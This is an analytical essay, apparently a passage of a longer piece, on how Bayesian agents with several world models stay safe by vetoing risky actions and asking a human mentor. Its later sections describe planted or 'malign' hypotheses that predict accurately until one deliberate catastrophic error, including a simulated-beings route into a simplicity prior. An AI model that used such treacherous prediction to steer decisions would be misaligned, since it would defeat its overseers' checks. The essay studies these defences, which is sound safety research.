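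### What the mentor adds

An agent with a very high β keeps many models like μ_E. Nearly every new action then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent can't learn on its own that an action is safe without trying it. But the mentor can try it. If the mentor presses the red button and the rewards continue, μ_E's weight drops to zero at once, because μ_E assigned that observation a probability of zero.

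Cohen and Hutter's agent uses a partly random procedure to decide when to ask its mentor. At each step it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor's behaviour, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight. It then calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. The mentor chooses the action if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the agent's best worst-case value is zero.

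The agent provably does at least as well as its mentor eventually, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls towards zero. Keeping μ_E does not prevent this, because μ_E matches the true environment as long as nobody causes E. Both results hold only in the limit and give no indication of how long the agent takes to get there.

The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is.

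The mentor doesn't need to recognise a catastrophe in advance, but could still cause one, because the theorem guarantees only that the agent won't do so first. Cohen also questions how useful the agent would be at a β high enough for anyone to trust it, since it might never become much better than a human.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses the same kind of cut to make an imitator more cautious. The system keeps the highest-weighted models of how a trusted person behaves and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that the system asks for help instead of acting. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models, so it leaves some probability on actions the person might never take, and a reward-maximising system can exploit this.

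Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, do without a cut. Their agent averages over all its models and so never drops one. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the models allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. If models with a combined weight of *q* predict −L for ever, the expected value of carrying on is at most

1 − (L + 1) × *q*

A mentor takes over whenever the expected value is −1 or lower, which always happens once the weight *q* reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,999, a weight of 0.1% is enough. A contrived model can still stop the agent, but its influence is proportional to its weight, whereas in the 2020 design it can stop the agent whatever its weight until the agent drops it.

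Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough relative to the complexity of E, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. The required L doesn't depend on the weight of the true model, which they consider an improvement on the 2020 bound. Their proof attaches the clause about E to every model that fits the history, not just to the true one, so the contrived versions keep their share of the weight even if the true model has lost most of its own.

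The protection also covers later occurrences of E, since a clause can predict disaster the second or tenth time E happens as easily as the first. If L is a thousand times the minimum, the agent will not cause E unaided until mentors have caused it at least 36 times.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a small *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, without knowing their average payoffs. Each of the ten arms had some of ten possible features, which the agent could see, and a hidden list determined which features were worth a point. An arm's average payoff was its number of valuable features, and individual payoffs varied randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

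Ten features allow 1,024 possible lists. Each list was a model, and the agent gave them all equal weight at the start. The bandit exploded if a payoff went above a threshold. Bengio and colleagues set the threshold at about the average payoff expected from the best arm, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. The agent favoured arms with high expected payoffs. An episode ended when the bandit exploded, when the guardrail rejected every arm, or after 25 steps.

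They compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, at several values of the threshold C:

| Guardrail | It rejects an arm if the chance of an explosion is above C according to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| α-set | any model that survives the cut | Depended strongly on α |
| Single cautious model | the model with the highest product of weight and estimated harm | About as cautious as the α-set with a low α |
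| Posterior average | the weighted average of all the models | No explosions at low C, frequent explosions at higher C |
| True model | the true model, which the agent would not normally know | Almost no explosions at low C, many at C = 10% |

Even a guardrail that uses the true model fails if it allows too much risk at each step. An agent that took 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of an explosion, would have about a 93% chance of causing at least one.

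With α close to 0, the agent kept so many models that the guardrail rejected almost every arm, which made both explosions and rewards rare. With α close to 1, it kept little more than the single most probable model and seldom rejected anything, so explosions were frequent. Up to a point this earned more reward, but at C = 10% the explosions came early enough to reduce the reward too. With α in the middle, the guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse.

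These results make the theorem's guarantee hard to use. Each model had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% assurance of keeping the true one requires α to be below about 0.005%. At that end of the range, the guardrail rejected nearly everything. At the middle values, the agent could earn something, but using the worst case over the kept models had no consistent advantage over using a plain weighted average.

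Another test measured how often the highest estimate among the kept models was at least as high as the true chance of an explosion. The agent chose arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions to end the episode. At larger values of α, the highest estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, it was usually too low when α was large. The good overall record came from the safer arms.

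### When the true model is missing

In the bandit game, the true model was always in the set, and the agent could calculate its posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues' harm bounds and Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem make the same assumptions. If the true model is missing, even unlimited data may not help. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent's only two models put the chance of heads at 70% and 30%. Bengio and colleagues show that each model's weight then repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1. An agent that drops models by the evidence against them would drop each in turn, and each time it would be confident in a wrong model.

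*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft from 2026, argues that the assumption is circular because checking that the set contains an adequate model of the world amounts to solving the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the draft under its rule against text written with language models. The draft's claim that the bound has no fallback is too strong, because when the data are independent draws, the posterior still settles on the models closest to the truth.

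That fallback is weak protection against catastrophe, because a model can predict everyday data very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster. A better reply to the charge of circularity is that an agent can include the true model without being able to identify it. Cohen and Hutter suggest including all computable models, a set broad enough to make it harmless to assume that the true model is in it. But nobody can run such an agent, and spreading the prior over so many models leaves most of them with tiny weights, so α has to be very small or β extremely close to 1.

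In a later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that estimates the posterior probability of harm and withholds its answer when that probability is too high. They claim safety only relative to the posterior, not the real world, and acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong because of a bad prior, too little data or a missing true model.

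Another response is to use hypotheses that leave some probabilities open, instead of assigning weights to every uncertainty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes this approach and evaluates each policy by its value in the worst case that the hypotheses allow. Such a hypothesis can describe part of the world correctly and leave the rest unspecified, so the agent doesn't need a complete and true model, but the real world must still be among the cases that its hypotheses allow.

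Even with the true model in the set, a real agent can only approximate its posterior. One of Bengio's co-authors, introducing the 2024 work on the Alignment Forum, agreed with the likely objection that obtaining a reliable Bayesian system is the hard part. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio hopes that more computing power will bring the estimates closer to the true posterior, so that safety improves as AI systems grow more powerful. But he also asks how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the estimates of risk.

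Those errors may be worst for the models that matter most here. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies a predictor that is accurate on average over its training data. Its errors can be concentrated in worlds with low prior weight and in the results of actions that were rare in training. The two effects can multiply. If the true world has a prior weight of 1/1,000, and the agent takes some action ten times as often as the training data did, the limit on the error grows by a factor of up to 10,000. Training therefore does little to make the predictor represent a low-weight model correctly, even when the safety proof depends on that model.

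Suwandi also considers a counterexample in which an approximate agent defers to its mentor at the same moments as the ideal agent. The approximate agent may still be unsafe, because this agreement does not ensure that it avoids the event.

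## The cost of never dropping a model

An agent that never drops a model can't discard the one that is right, but it also keeps every model that is wrong. Suppose each of N models has a probability q of raising a false alarm about a safe action, and their errors are independent. All N approve the action with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one veto is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If any one of 50 models can veto an action, and each independently raises a false alarm on 2% of safe actions, the agent will reject 64% of safe actions. With 20 models it would reject 33%, and with 200 it would reject 98%. For the agent to reject only 5% with 50 models, each model could raise a false alarm on only about one in a thousand safe actions.

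The agent rejects safe plans much more often when they have several steps. If a plan must pass all 50 models at each of ten steps, and the models' errors are independent from step to step, only about one safe plan in 24,000 passes.

### Correlated models

If the 50 models were copies of one another, they would all err together and the chance of a false veto would be 2%. Real sets tend to fall between identical and fully independent models. Suppose the models form five independent families of ten, and the members of each family share data and always agree. The chance of a false veto is then 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%.

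Correlation between models also weakens the protection they provide. If each model has a 10% chance of predicting a particular catastrophe, 50 independent models have a 99.5% chance of including at least one that predicts it. If the 50 models instead fall into five independent families, and models in the same family always agree, the chance is 41%. A set of models may therefore seldom block safe actions only because few of the models are independent.

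A model's errors can also be correlated from one action to the next. The formula assumes they are independent, but a model that wrongly predicts disaster from anything new will block every new action, not 2% of them, however accurate the other 49 models are.

Defenders of the veto can reply that a false alarm does less harm than a catastrophe. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 actions are worth +1 each and the other is a disaster worth −100. An agent that ignores every veto ends up with 899. Now suppose an agent has 50 independent models, at least one of which foresees the disaster. If it obeys every veto, it avoids the disaster but takes only 364 of the safe actions, so it does better only if the disaster is worse than about −635. The death of everyone on Earth would easily meet that threshold, but a spoiled batch of files would not.

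The defenders can also bring in a mentor, so that a false alarm causes a delay rather than a permanent loss. If the mentor never errs and each review takes 0.1 off the agent's total, the cautious agent ends up with about 935 and beats the agent that ignores vetoes. But the mentor has to review 636 of the 1,000 actions, and the advantage disappears if the mentor has less than about a 64% chance of recognising the one real disaster.

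### Pascal's mugging

All vetoes count equally in these figures, as they do under the unanimity rule. The table shows what happens in the twenty-model example as the lone model's weight falls and the other nineteen share the remaining weight.

| Weight of the lone model | Average value of acting | Choice by expected utility | Choice by unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −8.16 | Do not act | Do not act |
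| 5% | −0.61 | Do not act | Do not act |
| 1% | +0.60 | Act | Do not act |
| One in a billion | +0.90 | Act | Do not act |

In the bottom row, the agent gives up 0.90 to avoid an expected loss of 0.00000003.

Maximising expected utility has a similar weakness, though it takes a more extreme case to expose it. In the blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill an unimaginable number of people. The number is far too long to write out in digits, but a short formula defines it. A prior that favours short programs therefore can't make the threat improbable enough to offset its size. Yudkowsky worries that an AI built on such a prior would follow the calculation where a human would dismiss the threat.

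The philosopher Nick Bostrom presents the problem as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger has forgotten his gun, so he promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days, delivered by magic, in exchange for his wallet. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 happy days, which exceeds the value of the wallet, so Pascal, who maximises expected utility, hands it over.

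Muggers of this kind have to raise the stakes as their credibility falls, but a model under the unanimity rule does not. In the twenty-model example, a model with a weight of one in a billion would have to predict a loss of about 900 million to stop an agent that maximises expected utility. Under unanimity, it only has to assign the action a slightly lower value than the status quo.

The usual defences against the mugger don't help either. One is to limit how bad an outcome can be. If no loss can exceed 100, a model with less than about 0.9% of the weight cannot stop an expected-utility maximiser, whatever it predicts, but it can still trigger a veto. Another defence is to point out that an opposite promise is just as likely. The two promises can cancel in an average, but a prediction of a wonderful outcome cannot cancel a veto.

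Defenders of keeping every model have a good answer to Pascal's mugging, because the mugger wants Pascal to act. An agent under the unanimity rule would refuse to pay, since nearly all its models rate paying as a loss. A far-fetched model can stop such an agent from acting but can't make it act, and a mentor with ordinary common sense can later dismiss the model and let the agent proceed. Maximin offers less protection. A maximin agent pays if one model predicts mass death unless it does and no model predicts anything as bad if it pays.

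### Ignoring very small probabilities

An agent could avoid both problems by treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) defends this policy in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". A person has only one life, and so can't count on a rare win to make up for the losses, as a gambler who could repeat a long shot millions of times might. Monton therefore thinks it reasonable to avoid a choice that will probably make that life go badly, even if its expected utility is higher.

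In 1777, the naturalist Buffon proposed disregarding any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. That was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which such men did not worry about. Kosonen's Oxford thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), lists other proposed thresholds, including Condorcet's 1 in 144,768 and Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion.

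Whether a lone model keeps its veto depends heavily on the threshold. With Monton's figure, Pascal keeps his wallet, because one in 10 quadrillion falls below it. But a model with a weight of one in a billion is two million times above that figure and would keep its veto. Buffon's figure would remove that model, along with any correct model that started with little weight.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities offers a version of the policy that fits lone models better. Its paper *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* separates a small chance *within* a model from a small credence *in* a model. The odds on a casino's roulette wheel are known, and even a tiny known chance can be worth acting on. But when our credence in a model is very low, our evidence is often too coarse for us to tell one in a billion from one in a trillion. Rethink Priorities argues that we may sometimes round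 such credences down to zero. On this view, the agent should take seriously a small risk predicted by a well-supported model, but may ignore a barely credible model, however large the risk it predicts.

There are several objections to ignoring small probabilities, and most of them apply with equal force to dropping models below a fixed weight.

An agent that ignores sufficiently improbable disasters has to choose a probability threshold. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that a gamble just above the threshold is hardly less objectionable than one just below it. If the threshold is one in a million, the agent ignores a risk slightly below it that would kill a billion people, but acts to avoid a risk slightly above it that would kill one. Beckstead and Thomas consider this untenable. A forum post from October 2025, *Thresholds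 for Pascal's Mugging*, notes how little discussion there has been of principled thresholds.

Whether a possibility seems improbable enough to ignore depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, yet some order always comes up. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen applies this to catastrophes, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics pose a 1 in 30 existential risk over the next hundred years. Spread evenly, this is about 1 in 26 million for any given hour, so an agent that considered each hour separately could ignore the risk entirely. Similarly, if an agent splits a model that has 1% of the weight evenly into a million slight variants, each variant has a weight of only 1 in 100 million.

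If an agent ignores one-in-a-million risks of disaster and takes a million independent actions that each carry one, it has about a 63% chance of causing a disaster. Kosonen gives the example of an asteroid approaching many defence systems, each with a negligible chance of stopping it, though together they would probably succeed. If every operator ignores the tiny chance of making a difference, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

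Kosonen also considers money pumps, sequences of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. She thinks they may be one of the most challenging problems for all versions of the policy. But Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that agents who avoid bets merely because the odds are unknown are also vulnerable to money pumps under general conditions. Maximin is a standard way to represent this kind of caution, so the objection doesn't clearly favour either side.

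It would be too quick to conclude that an agent should never ignore anything. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten if the person accepts a 0.1% cut in the probability of getting them, and then repeats the offer. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is below 1 in 10^21. From cases like this, they derive a choice between three unattractive kinds of theory:

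- *timid* theories, which sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny drop in probability
- *reckless* theories, which give up any sure thing for a minute chance of something vast enough
- *non-transitive* theories, in which A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C

The same choice arises for bad outcomes. Under a reckless theory, an agent would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a minute chance of vastly more. The veto goes further, because the disaster doesn't need to get worse as it becomes less likely.

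The objections to a threshold don't justify the veto, because an agent can keep an improbable model and give it only as much influence as its weight warrants, as Ebtekar and Cohen's agent does.

Defenders of the veto can still argue that a small probability is not necessarily negligible. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* observes that people routinely prevent, or insure against, one-in-a-million risks. Discarding a model with a probability that low may lead to an irreversible loss. The defenders would rather have a mentor review each doubtful veto than set a threshold in advance. This helps little when the set contains millions of barely credible models, because the mentor would have to examine those too.

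### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers and philosophers have had much the same argument about the *precautionary principle*, which says that governments should act against a serious threat without waiting for scientific proof. The principle's effect depends on how much evidence of a threat it requires. In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson considered a version that requires almost none, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies a remedy.

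Manson compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that a chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The problem with the wager is that there are many possible gods, and some might punish the belief that another rewards. Similarly, a remedy for one possible disaster might cause another. A treaty to cut carbon emissions might, for all anyone can prove, cause a depression that ends in a nuclear war. If the mere possibility of disaster is enough to rule out an action, the principle forbids the treaty as well as the emissions.

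The unanimity rule has this problem whenever the agent is free to include any model that fits the data, because someone can write a contrived model that predicts disaster from almost any new action.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the principle by narrowing it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he endorsed preparing for the worst case only under conditions from John Rawls. Decision makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what caution secures, and face alternatives with unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, which excludes far-fetched stories about treaties and nuclear war.

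This restriction is sensible, but it is a large concession, because whoever decides which models are realistic is dropping the others. That decision is closer to trimming by evidence than to trimming by disagreement, since a threat can be realistic even if only one expert predicts it. The restriction would also be a problem for Cohen and Hutter, because their agent's guarantee depends on contrived models, which a test of realism would presumably remove.

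Gardiner's condition about gains also limits when the veto is appropriate. An agent can easily do without the benefit of tidying a disk, but when it is choosing whether to release a vaccine, it cannot be indifferent to the lives the vaccine would save.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing because every option carries risks, including inaction. A regulator that delays a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves others without a treatment that might have saved them. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

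Sunstein still accepted that guarding against the worst case can make sense when a risk is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, as long as the costs and the risks created by the precautions are also considered. This is about the best reply defenders have, since it rests on the severity of the loss and not on a general preference for doing nothing. But delay is not always reversible, because even if a delayed drug reaches the market next year, the patients who died in the meantime can't be brought back.

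### When the status quo is dangerous

Sunstein's complaint matters most when a model predicts disaster from the status quo. Suppose an agent controls a reservoir behind an old dam and can either leave the water level as it is, which is the status quo, or lower it. Model X predicts that lowering the water will flood a town downstream. Model Y predicts that the dam will burst if the water stays high. The table gives the value of each option.

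| | Leave the water | Lower the water |
|---|---|---|
| Eighteen models | 0 | +1 |
| Model X | 0 | −30 |
| Model Y | −1,000 | +1 |

Under the unanimity rule, model X's prediction of a flood is enough to keep the water behind the dam, just as one model's prediction was enough to block the lockdown in the epidemic example. Model Y predicts a far greater disaster, a burst dam, but the rule gives it no veto because that disaster would come from doing nothing. Even if the other eighteen models made the same prediction as Y, X's prediction would still block the release of water.

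Other decision rules give different answers. A maximin agent lowers the water, because the worst outcome of lowering it is −30 and the worst outcome of leaving it is −1,000. An agent that averages the models with equal weights also lowers it, because leaving the water is then worth −50 and lowering it −0.55. A guardrail that requires an action to be safe according to every model, and that counts doing nothing as an action, permits neither option.

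Under unanimity, the agent's choice also depends on what counts as the status quo. If the gates were already open and the water was falling, the agent would keep lowering it, because a change is better only under model X. So the same twenty models can lead to either action, depending on the gates' initial position.

Designers can reduce the problem by choosing a default that is safe for most purposes, such as handing the decision to a mentor. This works if the mentor answers before the dam gives way. Defenders generally reply that irreversible loss is worse than delay, but that argument counts against them here because, if model Y is right, delay causes the irreversible loss.

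### The unilateralist's curse

A final objection concerns groups in which any one member can settle a question alone. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, imagine several well-meaning agents, each able to launch the same project. Each estimates the project's value with some random error and launches it if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic agent therefore decides for everyone, and a harmful project is more likely to be launched when there are more agents. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one of four agents launches the project is about 50%.

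The same mathematics applies, with the sign reversed, when any one member can *spoil* a project. Bostrom and colleagues take their example from Norse myth, in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything weeps except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld.

A set of models under the unanimity rule is a group of this kind. Suppose twenty models estimate an action's value with independent errors of the same size as before, and the status quo is worth 0.

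| True value of the action | Chance that a given model blocks it | Chance that at least one of twenty blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 15.9% | 96.8% |
| +2 | 2.3% | 36.9% |
| +3 | 0.1% | 2.7% |

The rule biases the agent towards caution, even though none of the models is biased that way, because each decision is based on the model with the most pessimistic error. As a result, the agent refuses nearly all actions that are merely good and takes only outstanding ones.

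Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. One is a majority vote, which they recommend partly because it effectively uses the median estimate, which resists outliers. For a model set, this is trimming by disagreement, with all the drawbacks of the median. Another is for each member to reconsider its estimate on the assumption that everyone else disagrees. A member whose vote is decisive probably has the largest error, so it should block only if its estimate is well below zero. In their model with four members, where true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best cut-off by symmetry is about −1.

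This second remedy is less likely to discard a lone model that predicts a real disaster. It screens out mildly negative estimates, which are often noise, but it would keep an estimate of −29.3 if errors were typically around 1. However, errors about rare disasters may not follow a bell curve, so even an estimate that far out may be a mistake.

The argument also assumes that the members err independently. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* describes a population in which 90% take their opinion from the same guru. The majority opinion carries no more information than the guru's own, and the dissenting 10%, who follow many different teachers, may be the better guide. Similarly, if nineteen of twenty models share one source, that source decides the vote.

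Defenders of the veto can point out that the two versions of the curse have the same mathematics but different consequences. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is more severe when an initiative is irreversible. An agent that wrongly holds back can often try again later, but a project launched by mistake may be impossible to undo.

A mentor who can approve blocked actions also removes much of the bias. Bostrom and colleagues show that a group can remove the unilateralist's curse by leaving the decision to one member, even one picked by an arbitrary rule such as height, because one person's random errors don't favour either answer. If the mentor judges as well as one model, and independently of the rest, the chance that an action worth +1 stays blocked falls from 96.8% to about 15%. But although at least one of the twenty models will almost certainly block a harmful action worth −1,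 the mentor will wrongly approve it 15.9% of the time.

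## Why a planted model can look like a correct lone model

A *planted model* is one whose predictions an adversary chose in order to change what the agent does. Random errors fall on large and small decisions alike, so most of them do little harm, but an adversary would save a planted model's errors for the decisions that matter most. The obvious plan is to have the model predict accurately until it has enough weight to affect the agent's decisions, and then make one deliberate error.

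A good predictive record offers little protection against a planted model. Demski (2021) explains in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that a prior can be close to ideal for prediction and still be a poor basis for decisions, because rare errors can be catastrophic if someone chooses which errors occur. A model that is wrong once in a million predictions is 99.9999% accurate whether the error concerns a restaurant booking or a power station. Demski calls any hypothesis with catastrophic output *malign*, so a planted model that causes a catastrophe is one kind of malign hypothesis.

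A planted model can wrongly predict that a dangerous action is safe. Under the unanimity rule, this has no effect as long as the true model is in the set, because the true model still blocks the action. But a planted model can also wrongly predict that a safe action will lead to disaster, and that prediction is enough to block the action. As with a correct lone model, the planted model has an excellent record, no other model predicts disaster, and nobody has tried the action.

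An agent can't use past data to tell a planted model from a correct lone model. Like μ_E, the contrived model that protects Cohen and Hutter's agent, a planted model can make the same predictions as the true model until a chosen moment. Until then, the ratio of the two models' weights stays at its prior value.

### How an adversary could get into the prior

Someone with access to an agent's training could plant a model directly. Alignment researchers also discuss a stranger route, which requires no access at all. It starts from a simplicity prior, which halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program:

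1. A short program can specify the physical laws of some universe and simulate it.
2. If the simulation runs long enough, intelligent beings with goals of their own may evolve in it.
3. The beings may work out that an agent somewhere treats the program's output as a prediction, and arrange for that output to be accurate.
4. When a false prediction would change the agent's world in a way they want, they supply one.

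The program can be short because it specifies only the laws, and the beings and their plan follow from them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed an early version of this argument, defends it in the comments on Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). He thinks models containing such beings would clearly win out over simple models of physics if computation were unlimited.

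Planted models might win because the true model must specify both the laws of physics and which part of the universe the agent's data come from, and specifying the location takes extra bits. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, concedes in the same discussion that a simulation could save many of those bits. Beings who wanted to influence important decisions would focus on situations where agents make them, so the simulation would help to explain why the agent is in such a situation.

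Demski doubts that a planted model needs a much longer program than an honest one, even though it has to plan a betrayal as well as predict the world. If the data describe people, even an honest model needs some representation of goals and planning, and a planted model can reuse it. Adding a short piece of code may also be enough to turn any honest model into a treacherous one. If that code took 20 bits, the planted version would start with about a millionth of the honest model's weight, which is small but far from negligible when the stakes are high.

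No real computer could simulate a whole civilisation to make a prediction, so the story about alien beings applies only to idealised agents. The added code does not need that much computing power. Even so, Demski argues only that nobody knows how to rule out malign hypotheses, not that they are common.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents a learner that limits what planted models can do. It imitates a mentor (the paper's "demonstrator") much as the cautious imitator in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* does. It chooses which models of the mentor to keep with the α test that Bengio and colleagues later used in their guardrail. It then takes each action only with the lowest probability that any kept model gives that action, and otherwise asks the mentor.

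Suppose the learner is driving and keeps two models. One predicts that the mentor would brake with probability 90% and swerve with probability 10%, and the other predicts 20% and 80%. The learner brakes with probability 20%, swerves with probability 10% and asks with probability 70%.

If the true model is in the set, a planted model can lower an action's probability but can't raise it above the probability the true model gives it. So the learner never does on its own what the mentor would never do, and a planted model can only make it ask the mentor more often.

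Cohen and colleagues illustrate the design with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The learner has 531,441 models of the travel agent's habits, and a client quits once the recommendations look clearly wrong. No client quit in 20 runs of 32,768 steps each. Three steps in eight called for a recommendation, and the learner asked on about 4% of those steps, or about 487 times per run.

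In this example, with equal priors and an α of 10^−14, the chance that the true model ever drops out of the kept set is at most about one in 190 million. The theorem about questions is much weaker. It limits the sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking to about 2 × 10^50. Questions must therefore become rare eventually, but the limit is too large to usefully restrict them over 32,768 steps.

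The limit grows quickly as the true model's prior weight falls. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a weakness and suspect that a better proof could improve the limit. Christiano's example shows that no proof could entirely remove the limit's dependence on that weight.

### Four hypotheses, four decisions

Suppose there are N hypotheses with equal weight, one true and the rest bad, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. In one decision, all the bad hypotheses favour the same catastrophic action and only the true one predicts disaster. In each of the others, the majority favours the right action and a single bad hypothesis falsely predicts that that action would be catastrophic. The agent doesn't know which decision is the dangerous one.

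With N = 4, the hypotheses might predict the following about the action that most of them favour:

| Decision | True hypothesis | Bad hypothesis A | Bad hypothesis B | Bad hypothesis C | What the action would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Disaster | Safe | Safe | No harm |
| 2 | Safe | Safe | Disaster | Safe | No harm |
| 3 | Disaster | Safe | Safe | Safe | Catastrophe |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Disaster | No harm |

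Each row has three predictions of "safe" and one of "disaster". An agent that trims by disagreement takes the favoured action every time, so it is right about decisions 1, 2 and 4 but causes a catastrophe at decision 3. With a thousand hypotheses it would be right 99.9% of the time and still cause the catastrophe. An agent that acts on every lone prediction of disaster avoids the catastrophe but gives up all the safe actions.

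The agent can't use the weights to choose a hypothesis, because all four start with the same weight and have the same record until they first disagree. It has to ask the mentor. Each answer rules out the hypotheses that were wrong, which eliminates A after decision 1, B after decision 2 and C after decision 3. Only the true hypothesis is left, so the agent needs no help with decision 4.

In general, the agent may have to ask N − 1 times. With a million hypotheses, that is up to 999,999 questions, or about half a million on average if the dangerous decision is equally likely to come at any point. The true hypothesis has prior weight 1/N here, so the number of questions grows in proportion to the inverse of that weight. An ordinary Bayesian predictor's total error grows only with the logarithm of that inverse, which is about 20 in base 2 for a million hypotheses.

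Cohen accepts the arithmetic but finds the example "pretty preposterous" as a description of real hypotheses. If an agent's first observation were a particular paragraph of English, he would expect at least half of the hypotheses that started with more weight than the truth to have predicted something else. If each observation eliminated half of these hypotheses, a million would be gone after about 20 observations, before any of them could do harm. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a series of questions to the mentor.

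This is a good reply for hypotheses that are merely wrong. But planted models predict ordinary data as well as the truth does, so ordinary data can't eliminate them. Christiano points out that the rapid progress must therefore end once any planted models are the only rivals left.

Cohen thinks the remaining burden is still bearable. One question eliminates a hypothesis that errs, however much weight it had, along with any planted models that err at the same moment. The models would have to spread their errors over many decisions to exhaust the mentor, but no adversary gains by using its own model's one error to help the others. Christiano replies that if a billion competent planted models face a mentor who will answer only a billion questions, at least one should find an opportunity about as good as the billionth best.

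Another commenter imagines the planted models all imitating the true model until it drops out of the kept set, and then erring together. Cohen's argument is stronger here, because a low enough α makes the true model unlikely ever to drop out, however well the other models imitate it.

### Kosoy's rule

Kosoy proposed a way to ask fewer questions when malign hypotheses have little total weight. To keep the sketch simple, there are two actions, 0 and 1, and each hypothesis predicts with certainty which one the mentor would choose. The rule uses two numbers:

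- δ is a lower limit on the true hypothesis's prior weight, so the agent drops every hypothesis below it at the start. (In Bengio and colleagues' bound, δ was a probability of failure.)
- ε is an upper limit on the total prior weight of all the malign hypotheses.

Let p0 be the combined prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict action 0, and p1 the same for action 1. The agent takes action 0 if p0 exceeds p1 by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1. It takes action 1 under the same conditions with 0 and 1 swapped. Otherwise it asks, and drops every hypothesis that got the answer wrong.

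Malign hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε, so if one action leads by more than ε, it would still lead without them. If all the hypotheses agree, the true one does too.

The number of questions follows from how much weight each answer removes. Let M be the total surviving weight, p0 + p1. The agent asks only when the two sides are within ε of each other, so the larger side holds at most (M + ε)/2. Whichever side is right, the surviving weight after the answer is no more than that:

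new M ≤ (M + ε)/2, which is the same as new M − ε ≤ (M − ε)/2

The part of M above ε thus at least halves with every question. M starts at no more than 1, so after log₂(1/ε) questions it is at most 2ε. From then on, each question removes at least one hypothesis, and each hypothesis has a weight of at least δ, so there can be at most 2ε/δ more questions. The total is of the order of

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

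Suppose malign hypotheses hold at most 0.1% of the prior weight and the truth holds at least one part in a million. Ten questions reduce the surviving weight to about 0.2%. That leaves room for at most 2,000 hypotheses, so the agent asks at most about 2,000 questions. Without the limit on malign weight, it might have needed a million.

The rule is consistent with Christiano's example. The three bad hypotheses in that example hold 75% of the weight, so ε must be at least 75%. A three-to-one majority leads by only 50 percentage points, which is less than ε, so the agent still asks whenever any hypothesis disagrees with the others.

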